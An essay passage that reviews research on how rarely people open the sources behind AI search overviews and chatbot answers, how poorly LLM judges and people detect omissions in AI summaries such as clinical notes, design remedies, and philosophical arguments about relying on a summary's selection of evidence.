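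Few of the experiments show how long the effects last. The studies of search pages, shopping and history all tested people within minutes of reading. In the accident experiment, people read the summary 24 to 48 hours after watching the video and took the test right after reading it. The experiment therefore shows that a summary can mislead people about what they saw a day or two earlier, but not how long they stay misled.

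The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from the 2024 witness experiment. Participants watched a video of a crime, and a chatbot then asked them misleading questions, such as one about a gun that wasn't there. They had as many false memories a week later as they did immediately afterwards. But a chatbot that interviews someone, responds to their answers and confirms their mistakes is a stronger influence than a summary they read once. Karell suggests that modest effects on opinion could add up for people who use chatbots often. The effects could also fade between summaries, or cancel out if the summaries lean in different directions. Experiments that show people one or two summaries on a single day can't show which of these happens.

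## How often readers open the sources

In the shopping experiment with reversed judgements, reading four customer reviews undid much of the effect of a bad summary, but the researchers showed those reviews to everyone. Ordinary readers have to choose to open the originals, and the best evidence is that they seldom do.

### Removing the overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized experiment on people's everyday searches. They paid 1,065 US adults who used Google in desktop Chrome to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 went to AI Mode for every search. In the first two groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't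 sure, so few could have changed their behavior because they guessed the study's purpose.

Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. PPC Land gives the results for those searches from the paper's June 2026 revision (the 38% cut in clicks mentioned earlier comes from the April draft):

| | With the overview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
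| Searches with no click to another website | 73% | 54% |

The overviews cut clicks by about 40%. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. After the two weeks, the researchers switched people who had kept the extension to the other group. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent.

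Few of the remaining clicks went to the links inside the overview. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, puts their share at about 7%, which makes them very rare per search:

0.07 × 0.37 ≈ 0.026

The desktop users clicked a cited source in the overview about once in every 39 searches that showed one. This understates how often they reached the sources, because they could also open the same pages from the ordinary results. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, about 70% of the domains cited in an overview also appeared on the first page of results. If every outside click had gone to one of the overview's sources, users would have opened a source in 27% of searches. The rate for these users therefore lies between roughly 3% and 27%.

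In the April draft, removing the overview from the top of the page, where Google usually puts it, raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search and nearly doubled clicks on the first ordinary result. Removing an overview from lower down had almost no effect on clicks. However, Google chooses the position, so the lower overviews may have appeared for different kinds of searches.

People who were comfortable with AI tools relied on overviews more. Hiding the overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search for this group, compared with 0.15 for everyone else. General trust in AI made no significant difference.

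People rated their search experience the same with or without overviews, including the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal told Seufert that the survey may have missed a small gain in convenience, because people answered it after two weeks of searching. The ratings also can't show whether the overviews left out anything important, because people usually didn't open a page that could have revealed an omission.

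A second randomized experiment supports the main result. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, describes a study of 1,100 people by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues. Removing Google's AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while sending people to AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points and reduced their trust in what they found. According to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), overviews reduced clicks by about 40% in both experiments on the searches where they appeared.

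### What Pew's browsing records add

The experiments recruited people willing to install an extension for money. Researchers at Pew Research Center had a more representative sample, but they could only observe it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, which included 68,879 distinct Google queries. They recorded what each person did immediately after visiting a results page:

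| Next action | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Overviews tend to appear for longer queries and for questions, so the gap might reflect what people were asking. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the query's length, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. They also gave each person their own baseline tendency to click, because otherwise a few people who rarely click and often ask questions that trigger overviews could produce the whole gap.

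With these controls, an overview went with roughly half the odds of a click:

e^(−0.68) ≈ 0.51

Halving the odds of a click from a 15% chance gives about 8%, so the controls barely changed the raw result. The gap was slightly narrower for longer queries. Individual habits made a much bigger difference than overviews did. Someone one standard deviation above average in their tendency to click had about five times the average person's odds of clicking.

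Chapekis and colleagues point out that the regression still can't show that overviews caused the drop. Google decides which queries get an overview, and it may choose those that a short answer can settle. The controls would treat two questions of the same length and grammar alike, even if one person wanted a date and the other wanted to read about a war.

Agarwal and Sen's later experiment helps show how serious this problem is. When they hid the overviews, people clicked an average of 0.61 times per search that would have had one and 0.66 times per search that wouldn't. People who saw the overviews clicked 0.38 and 0.63 times, and only about a fifth of the gap between these two figures would have existed without the overviews. The proportion may have been different in Pew's data, because Google showed overviews on only 18% of searches at the time.

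Pew's click rates are also lower than those in the experiment, with or without overviews. One reason may be that Pew collected the results pages again in April, ten days to six weeks after people had seen them. If someone had clicked a link that had since dropped out of the results, Pew would have recorded that person as leaving for an unrelated site. Pew also matched only the first three sources in each overview. The 1% figure is therefore probably somewhat low, but checking would still be uncommon even if the true rate were several times higher.

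### Google's objections

Google told MediaPost that the Pew study used a "flawed methodology and skewed query-set" and that it had seen no significant drop in total web traffic. It has since said that clicks are "relatively stable" but, as Search Engine Roundtable noted, published no data to support this, although its own records would settle much of the argument.

Total traffic can also stay level while overviews reduce clicks, if people search more for other reasons. Overviews did not noticeably increase searching in the experiment by Agarwal and Sen. On searches that triggered overviews, people who saw them made an average of about 16 outside clicks over two weeks, and people who didn't see them made between 23 and 24. Google's more recent claim of billions of weekly clicks from AI search, reported by PPC Land, also doesn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without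 AI. With 2.5 billion monthly users, one click each per week would be enough to reach that total.

Google has a better argument about which clicks disappear. Its head of Search, quoted in Engadget's *Google*, compared overviews to older features such as sports scores, which also answer some questions on the spot, and said that people who still click do so to "dig deeper". Readers would have lost little if overviews removed only hasty visits, but in the revised paper, people left pages just as quickly and stayed just as long whether or not they had seen overviews. By these crude measures, the extra visits people made without overviews seem to have been as serious as the rest.

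The effect on a single website can be much smaller than 40%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that overviews reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes that measure too. A site's total referrals can fall slightly even when referrals from searches with overviews fall sharply, because many of its visitors come from searches without them.

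### Chatbots and what people say they do

There is much less evidence on how often chatbot users open sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) is a preliminary study in which 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems and judged whether the answers were accurate. The task gave them a reason to check references, but the instructions didn't mention them. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

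Twelve students can't represent the public, and the systems date from mid-2025. The students may also have already known the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Still, checking was their assigned task, and people who are just looking something up have less reason to check.

A link can reassure readers who never open it. Aral and colleagues found that adding references significantly increased trust in AI search results. That trust may be reasonable if readers assume that a company wouldn't link to pages that contradict its answer, but they can't tell from the link alone which parts of those pages the summary left out.

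Surveys suggest much more clicking than browsing records do. *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a survey by the research company GWI in which 50% of daily users of AI Overviews, and 14% of occasional users, said they click on sources. Pew's records show clicks on sources in 1% of visits. The survey counts people who say they click, while the records count visits that include a click, so a person who opens one source in a hundred overviews can truthfully say that they click on sources. Some people probably also exaggerate.

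Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of clicking on a source each time they see an overview. The chance of having clicked at least once is then:

after 15 overviews: 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

after 69 overviews: 1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%

The survey's gap between daily and occasional users could arise even if both groups check the same small share of summaries. Clicking habits vary widely, so the real numbers won't fit this explanation exactly. But asking people whether they click on sources can't measure what share of summaries they check.

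### When checking is worth the time

Reading the sources behind every summary would defeat the purpose of having summaries. A reader who wants to use time well should read them when:

chance of being misled × loss if misled > cost of reading

Here "misled" means the summary leads to a worse decision than the sources would have. The rule assumes that reading the sources would reveal the problem, so it tends to overstate how much checking helps.

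Take a shopper who is about to buy a tablet on the strength of an AI summary of customer reviews. Reading the reviews would take ten minutes, which she values at £2.50. If the summary steers her to the wrong tablet, she will lose £50 reselling it. Reading is worthwhile if the chance of being misled is above 5%:

2.50 ÷ 50 = 0.05

She thinks about two summaries in a hundred would mislead her, which makes her expected loss £1 per purchase, so she sensibly skips the reviews. But if the real number is eight in a hundred, relying on the summaries would cost her £400 over 100 such purchases, while reading the reviews would take £250 worth of her time.

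She could correct her estimate if bad summaries looked bad. Suppose two of the eight contain something odd, such as a battery life that no tablet has, and the other six simply leave out a common complaint. An odd claim tells her to look further, and catching it may take only a minute because she can check that one sentence. The six with omissions look just like the 92 sound summaries. When she sees nothing odd, the chance that a summary is misleading is still:

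6 ÷ 98 ≈ 6.1%

That is above her 5% threshold, so she ought to read the reviews behind every summary that looks fine. But nothing in those summaries would raise her estimate above 2%. The missing complaints could even make her more confident, as in the experiments on one-sided legal arguments. An omission also takes more work to find than a false claim, because she has to read the reviews without knowing what to look for.

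Experience may not correct her estimate either, because if the tablet's battery fails, she may blame the manufacturer or bad luck.

Outside information can partly replace the missing warning. A doctor who knows that a strict reviewer would confirm an omission in about one in six AI-written notes can estimate the risk without relying on how a note reads. Most of those omissions won't change a treatment, so the chance of being misled is lower than one in six. But for a decision about a dangerous drug, that chance could still be far above the level that justifies checking. Shoppers have no comparable figure for review summaries.

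The calculation also depends on whose loss counts. For the councillor, an hour with the full report on the speed limit might cost £30 of her time. If a wrong vote would waste £20,000 of public money, reading the report is worthwhile when the chance of being misled is at least 0.15%. But the money isn't hers, and if she counts only her own embarrassment, valued at £200, the chance has to be at least 15%. A voter has even less to gain personally, since one vote rarely changes a result.

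### What people did before, and what a click means

Many searches end without a click even when there is no AI overview, which makes low click rates somewhat less worrying. Of the searches that would have had an overview, 54% ended with no click to another website when it was absent. Across all US Google searches in early 2026, the share was as much as 68%, according to an analysis by the research company SparkToro cited in UCLA Anderson Review. Search researchers call some of these cases "good abandonment", because the results page has already answered the question.

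But an old-fashioned results page offered little besides headlines and snippets, so anyone who wanted a fuller answer usually had to open a page, where they might find the caveats along with the finding. This was ordinary reading, which few people would have called checking. In the experiment, 46 of every 100 searches led to at least one outside page without the overview, and only 27 did with it. With the overview, people therefore missed a first look at the evidence in 19 more of every 100 searches, whether or not they would have double-checked a summary.

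Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking. Agarwal and Sen found a clear effect only for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. That category can include the time of sunset as well as the safety of a drug in pregnancy. Neither their experiment nor the Pew study sorted searches by how serious a mistake would be, so we can't tell from the averages whether people save their effort for serious questions or skip the sources regardless of the stakes.

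People who click on a source may not be checking a claim. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of AI search in one news publisher's archive, notes that readers may open an article for more detail, to verify a claim or to fill a gap in the answer. Readers who don't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest. In that study, people took in more information per search with AI than without it, so AI search doesn't always lead to less reading.

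People can also check a summary without clicking its links, by using what they already know or going directly to another site. This may be quicker on a phone, where an overview may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more". Click rates leave out this kind of checking, but they include visits in which the reader glanced at a page and learned nothing about the summary's accuracy. A reader who opens a cited page only to confirm one sentence may still miss what the summary left out.

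## Finding omissions and designing summaries that can be checked

A faithfulness check starts from the claims in the summary, so it can't show the councillor that the summary left out the bus times and the similar streets. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source and see whether each of its points appears in the summary.

### Spotting a gap

Language models have been poor at finding omissions even when the task was very simple. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and sets of changes to computer code. The score combined the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% overall but 30.9% on code. When the researchers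 inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

Fu and colleagues think the cause may lie in how these models process text. A model works out how strongly each piece of a text relates to the others, and a deleted line leaves no piece to relate. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% when the researchers marked each gap, which fits this explanation. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single dangerous omission may be especially hard to catch.

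All of these models now have successors. An ordinary file-comparison program would do the task perfectly, but it can't compare a summary with its source, because the summary rewords everything. Markers don't help either, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

### Testing judges on notes with known omissions

To test whether an LLM judge can detect omissions, researchers need summaries known to lack a particular fact. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an August 2026 paper by the team that counted errors in 565 scribe notes, provides 500 pairs of clinical notes for this purpose. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs such judges commercially.

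The researchers listed the facts in transcripts of acted and scripted consultations and prepared notes that contained those facts. They made flawed copies of the notes, 298 with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Removing a fact was difficult. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks.

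They tested eight judge designs, which covered every combination of three choices:

- whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also that nothing important was missing
- whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether it judged each note once or eight times

The judges rated a flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Two of the designs showed the same gap when run on a Gemini model.

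A judge in actual use has a harder task because it gets only one note, with no complete version to compare it with. The two designs that looked for missing information and answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The designs that gave scores flagged fewer complete notes but caught almost no omissions. The best of them flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

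Rewording the instructions made little difference. When the researchers deleted the company judge's instruction to ignore omissions, the share of omissions it caught fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Explicitly telling it to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%. With all three wordings, the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes. A program that automatically rewrote prompts and kept the better versions produced no reliable improvement on new notes.

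### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers stopped asking whether anything was missing and had the model work through a list:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. This leaves about 38 facts.
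3. A model checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

One open question becomes about 38 narrow ones, such as whether the note records the patient's clindamycin allergy. A model can answer each by searching for something specific.

On one set of notes, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while flagging notes with a low share of facts present caught 7.6%, with the same number of false alarms. The share of facts present is less useful because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes it. Complete notes averaged 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

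The prompt-rewriting program had arrived at the same idea. One of its prompts told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one, all in a single call to the model. This worked poorly until the researchers allowed the model to reason at length before answering. The results below come from the full set of test notes:

| | Step-by-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
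| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | about $0.14 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

The single prompt's figures are for a majority vote of three runs, so the cost is three times the 4.6 cents for one run. It catches more problems than the step-by-step method and costs less, but a reviewer who gets only a low score has to reread the whole note to find the problem. The step-by-step method lets the reviewer look directly for the clindamycin.

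The list alone provides only part of the benefit. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its accuracy on pairs rose from 57% to 63%. Answering separately for each fact on a similar list raised it to 79%.

The test may favour the step-by-step method, because the researchers also built the notes from lists of facts. They respond that a crude version, with different prompts and a list from a different model, ordered the pairs about as well. A doctor who didn't know which judgment came from which method also agreed with the step-by-step method on all ten notes where it differed from the best ordinary judge. The doctor was one of the paper's authors, so the crude version's result is better evidence.

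The step-by-step method is poor at finding invented material, since an invention doesn't remove any fact from the list. It correctly ordered only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, so anyone who uses it also needs a faithfulness check.

### When the fact is still somewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. In one test note, the examination section no longer recorded a critical finding, but the doctor's assessment still referred to it. The step-by-step method caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four, about as many as its false alarms alone would produce.

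This happens because the method checks whether the fact is somewhere in the note, and it is. Someone who reads the whole note can still find it, so this is the least harmful kind of omission. But in about nine cases out of ten, the remaining mention was under a different heading, and a pharmacist who looks only at the allergy list won't see an allergy mentioned in the plan for next month. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but have not yet tried it.

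### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a clinic has 600 AI-written notes and one in six contains an omission, roughly the rate that a strict reviewer would confirm. At the rates in the table above, the checks would sort them like this:

| | Step-by-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught, out of 100 | 25 | 37 |
| Complete notes flagged, out of 500 | 13 | 31 |
| Chance that a flagged note has an omission | 65% | 54% |
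| Chance that an unflagged note has an omission | 13% | 12% |

A flag is well worth following up, but a clean result is much less informative because it lowers the chance of an omission only from 17% to 12% or 13%. If the clinic displayed a clean result as a green tick, doctors could easily read too much into it.

A tick could even leave more omissions in the records than no check at all, if it led doctors to stop comparing summaries with their sources. In a study described below, clinicians who made this comparison unaided found about half of the omissions. If the clinic's doctors did as well, they would miss about 50 of the 100. If they read only the flagged notes closely, they would miss at least 63. The check helps if doctors use it in addition to their own comparison.

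Real notes are also messier than test notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the step-by-step method flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flagged notes in the second group probably do contain omissions, because the earlier review was strict about what it counted as an error. When the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, close to its results on the test notes. A clinic would have to set the threshold for its own notes before relying on the check.

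### Deciding which facts matter

A list of facts helps find omissions only if it leaves out trivial facts. The crude version of the method listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any were missing, so it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

*OmitEHR*, which learns importance from clinicians' past summaries, shows how much depends on that standard. It checks coverage only for the 100 sentences it ranks highest. In the 25-summary test described earlier, the researchers also ran a version in which a language model judged importance, again with ten suggested omissions per summary. Both versions used the same model to check coverage, so the difference came from how they ranked the sentences:

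| Omissions per summary | Importance learned from clinicians | Importance judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The version that learned from clinicians took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary, about a sixth as much as the other version. But nobody knows what share of all omissions it finds. Clinicians would have to read every record in full to measure that, at about 580 sentences each. The top 100 sentences included only about half of the sentences reflected in clinicians' own summaries, though many of the rest presumably repeat the same facts.

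The method also needs thousands of past summaries by experts, which hospitals have but most other organizations don't. A council could instead write down what its members need from any report on a trial, such as the cost, the objections and what happened in places that didn't take part. A checker with that list would have noticed the streets missing from the summary.

### Changing the source and watching the summary

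Karkehabadi and colleagues take a different approach. They alter one fact in the source, leave the summary alone, and measure how much less likely a language model finds the summary. For the speed-limit report, they might change the sentence about similar streets so that collisions there rose. A summary that mentioned the fall on those streets would now look wrong, and the model would give its words a lower probability. The councillor's summary doesn't mention those streets, so its probability should hardly move:

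change = average log-probability of the summary's words with the original source − the same average with the altered source

A small change therefore suggests an omission. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this score correctly picked out the summary that omitted the chosen fact 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts did so 64% of the time. When the researchers used alterations meant for other facts, the score's accuracy fell to 53–55%, so it does depend on altering the right fact.

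The score also depends on how the fact is worded. Rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning moved the summary's probability, and after the researchers subtracted that effect, accuracy fell to between 59% and 62%. Someone also has to choose which fact to alter, so the method can test for a known risk, such as an omitted allergy, but can't discover what else a summary left out.

### How well people find omissions

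Unlike the LLM judges, doctors don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. On average, they missed two-thirds of the drafts with errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that they caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each.

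So the physicians were about equally bad at both. Their rate for omissions was close to that of the two methods in the table above, but the tasks were too different for a proper comparison. A doctor may notice that a reply about a new drug lacks a warning because doctors know what such a reply should contain, but the councillor has no such knowledge of speed-limit trials.

People find more omissions when they can compare the text with its source or when the omission leaves a noticeable gap. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word often disrupts its sentence, but a well-written summary still reads smoothly when a fact is left out.

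### Telling the model to do better

It would be cheaper to prevent omissions and slanted wording than to look for them afterwards. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing the problems they measured, some of them for invented facts. They used the same older models as before, and no readers took part. For Llama-3-8B on product reviews, these were some of the results:

| | Similarity to all parts of the review | Tone changed |
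|---|---|---|
| No special method | 0.843 | 14.5% |
| Told to be unbiased and omit nothing | 0.889 | 15.2% |
| Each third summarized separately | 0.910 | 15.1% |
| Negative words made less likely | 0.858 | 13.6% |

Summarizing a text in segments is the most promising of these for omissions, because the model has to write something about every part of the document, including the end. But similarity is only a rough measure of coverage, since a summary can resemble every part of a review and still omit the one complaint that matters to the buyer. Giving each segment equal space also works poorly for documents such as the council's report, which might have all its costs in one short chapter.

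None of these methods did much to preserve tone. The best result, 13.6%, means nine fewer summaries in 1,000 changed the tone. The researchers achieved it by discouraging negative words, which is a strange way to pursue balance. The instruction to be unbiased slightly increased tone changes in product reviews and slightly reduced them in news interviews, from 21.9% to 21.0%. Differences this small could easily be noise. As with the earlier instructions to be accurate or preserve certainty, a developer shouldn't assume that asking for a better summary will produce one.

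### Showing readers what was left out

A summary could come with a list of the important points it omits. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a similar idea with clinicians. Their tool leaves the summary unchanged, marks statements that the source may not support, and shows source sentences that seem to be important omissions.

In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians without the tool found 50.4% of the omissions. With it, the share rose to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The 79.0% seems to include omissions that the tool displayed but the clinicians did not identify themselves, because their own detection rose only to 60.3%. The smaller gain is still useful, and is the most direct evidence here that a design can help readers notice what a summary leaves out.

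The tool's developers can choose how many omissions it may miss. They run it on example documents with known omissions and set its thresholds so that, on average, it should fail to display no more than 15%. In tests on five kinds of medical text, it displayed 89% to 92% of the omissions, but to do this it had to show a lot of text:

| Type of document | Sentences in the source | Share displayed |
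|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26% |
| Conversations with patients | 52 | 29% |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 62% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 359 | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72% |

A doctor who has to read 236 of the 359 sentences behind a discharge summary loses most of the benefit of having the summary. The tool shows this many sentences partly because its developers defined omissions broadly. GPT-5 labelled 61% of the sentences in those notes as important but missing, which is more than a summary a tenth as long as its source could include. A stricter definition would produce shorter lists, and OmitEHR's limit of ten suggestions is probably closer to what a busy reader would accept.

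A general warning that "this summary may leave out important information" takes very little space. In Enke's experiment, a one-line hint about hidden numbers led people to neglect them less, so a warning might have some effect at first. But a warning that appears on every summary can't help readers tell good summaries from bad ones, and they will probably stop noticing it.

A count would be more useful than the warning, and it need not be longer. "This summary covers three of the report's six findings" would tell the councillor that something is missing, which Milgrom's sceptical buyer needs to know before drawing any conclusions. "The report has three findings for the limit and three against" would be better still. The system has to produce the count from the report, though, because a model given only its own summary cannot count the findings it left out.

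### Links and second summaries

Evidence for the remaining designs is indirect. It comes from experiments on one-sided arguments and comparisons of medical notes, not from trials of the designs with people who read AI summaries.

Many AI answers link to a whole page. Linking to the exact passage would make a sentence quicker to check, and more people might then check it, though the low click rates reported earlier are a reason not to expect many more. These links help readers catch a changed number or a lost "may", but they help with omissions only if the missing point is close to the passage. The councillor may see the similar streets if the report discusses them in the next paragraph, but not if they are in an appendix. Passage-level links may also reassure readers who never open them, as ordinary links do.

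Links from the report to the summary would help more. If every passage used in the summary were highlighted in the report, the councillor could scroll through it in a minute or two and see that the chapters on buses and costs had no highlighting, even if she didn't know what to look for.

Another option is to have the system write the strongest case for each side from the same file. The favourable and critical summaries of the speed-limit report together cover all six findings. Students in Brenner and colleagues' study judged one-sided cases much better when they first had to consider how strong the other side's arguments were, so an actual opposing summary should help too. However, two summaries double the reading and risk false balance. If nine reports out of ten favoured the limit, two summaries of equal length would make the evidence look evenly divided. Putting the count above them would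 help to prevent this.

Asking several products for a summary also recovers some of what each leaves out, as the comparison of five scribes showed, but five summaries that are each a fifth as long as the source take about as long to read as the source itself. A program could instead compare the summaries and list the points that appear in only some of them. It would still miss anything that all the summaries omit, and agreement among them could make readers too sure that the source contained nothing else.

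### Checking a few points at random

The councillor can do a useful check without any special tool. She opens the report, picks a finding at random and looks for it in the summary. Three of the six findings are missing, so her chance of discovering at least one gap is:

one finding: 3 ÷ 6 = 50%

two findings: 1 − (3/6 × 2/5) = 80%

three findings: 1 − (3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4) = 95%

Checking a few facts at random works well when a summary has left out a large part of the evidence, but not when it lacks one crucial fact. If one fact out of 38 is missing from a clinical note, checking three at random will reveal it only 8% of the time. A doctor should therefore check directly for items that are dangerous to omit, such as allergies and doses, and use random checks to judge whether a summary is broadly representative. The choice must also actually be random, because someone who opens a report at the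 first page will keep checking the introduction, which some models already cover more heavily than other sections.

An organization can do the same with whole summaries by comparing a random sample with their sources. This gives readers an error rate, which they need to decide when checking is worth the time, though it won't show which of the other summaries are faulty. If reviewers find omissions in 17 of 100 summaries and haven't missed any, the true rate is probably between 11% and 26%. If they catch only half of the omissions, as the unaided clinicians did, and each faulty summary has a single omission, a true rate of one in six will look like one in twelve.

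## Whether a person who judges from a summary is still weighing the evidence

Even when a summary passes every check, its reader is working from evidence that was selected for her. Whether she is still weighing the evidence depends on what weighing means. On a reasonable definition, a person weighs evidence when each consideration affects her verdict as much as its strength warrants. A correct verdict isn't enough to show that she did this, since a juror could reach one by tossing a coin.

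Take a judge who has to decide whether a homeowner must pay a builder for a new roof. The file runs to 400 pages, but only six pieces of evidence matter. Suppose we could put a number on the strength of each, positive if it favours the builder and negative if it favours the homeowner:

| Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|
| The homeowner signed a form accepting the work | +3 |
| The homeowner sent a message praising the roof | +2 |
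| Photographs show a tidy finish | +1 |
| An independent surveyor found that the new roof leaks | −5 |
| A decorator charged the homeowner for repairing water damage | −2 |
| A neighbour often saw the builder leave early | −1 |

If the judge just adds the numbers, the total is −2 and the homeowner should win. The homeowner should also win if the total is zero, because the builder brought the claim and has to prove it. Real evidence doesn't come with numbers, and one piece often changes the meaning of another, but the example can still show what happens when the judge reads a clerk's memorandum instead of the file.

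### The argument that the weighing has moved

Suppose the memorandum has room for three of the six items. The judge will find for the builder if the clerk includes the form, the message and the photographs, and for the homeowner if the clerk includes the other three. As with the two summaries of the speed-limit report, both versions are true and equally complete. The judge may think hard about every item she reads, but the clerk has decided the case by choosing which items she reads.

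On this view, leaving something out is a way of weighing it. A clerk who omits the surveyor's report gives it no weight, and the judge can't correct that if she doesn't know the report exists. An Australian appeal court raised this objection when a minister had read only his department's summary of a man's case. It called complete reliance on such a summary "an assessment of the worth of the representations by others". The High Court of Australia quoted that passage in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) but overturned the ruling.

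The objection rests on a general principle that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950, the requirement of total evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes it, a person should base a degree of belief on all the relevant evidence available at the time. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes incremental support from overall support. Evidence gives a claim incremental support if it makes the claim more probable than before. Overall support is how probable the claim is given all the evidence. The signed form gives the builder's claim incremental support, yet the claim fails on the whole file. A memorandum can therefore describe the form perfectly and still mislead the judge about the claim's overall support.

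Whether the judge has met the requirement depends on what "available" means. If it covers everything she could find by opening the file, she hasn't met it. If it covers only what she has in front of her, her evidence is the three items plus whatever she knows about how the clerk chose them, and she can meet the requirement by allowing for the selection, as in the calculation with ten reports. But that only helps her decide how confident to be, so she may be suitably cautious about the builder's claim and still give the surveyor's report no weight.

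Some philosophers think AI makes the problem deeper. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. It argues that a language model has no way to test or withdraw a claim, because it only ranks words by how likely they are. If that is right, nobody weighed the evidence the summary left out, and a person who judges from the summary has no summarizer's judgment to rely on.

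This seems too strong. In Zyskind's tests, models recognized most of their own overstatements when asked to check them against the papers, so they can do something that at least works like evaluation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a very different view, describing language models as agents that pursue goals to do with knowledge and curate the information people receive. The original objection applies to a human clerk too, so it doesn't depend on which view is right.

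### Why relying on others can be rational

Nobody could meet a strict requirement of total evidence for everything they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to do it for all. He argues that such a belief can still be rational if he has good reasons to think someone else has good reasons for it.

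Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Teams in five regions then measured 300,000 events and isolated 47 of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how the group arrived at a particular number in the paper. If knowing a result required personally weighing all the evidence for it, none of the authors knew the paper's result. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group. If it belongs to the group, the judge and her clerk could weigh the file together, even though only the clerk has read it.

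Hardwig argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient who reads a little about an illness and overrules the doctor will usually do worse than one who defers.

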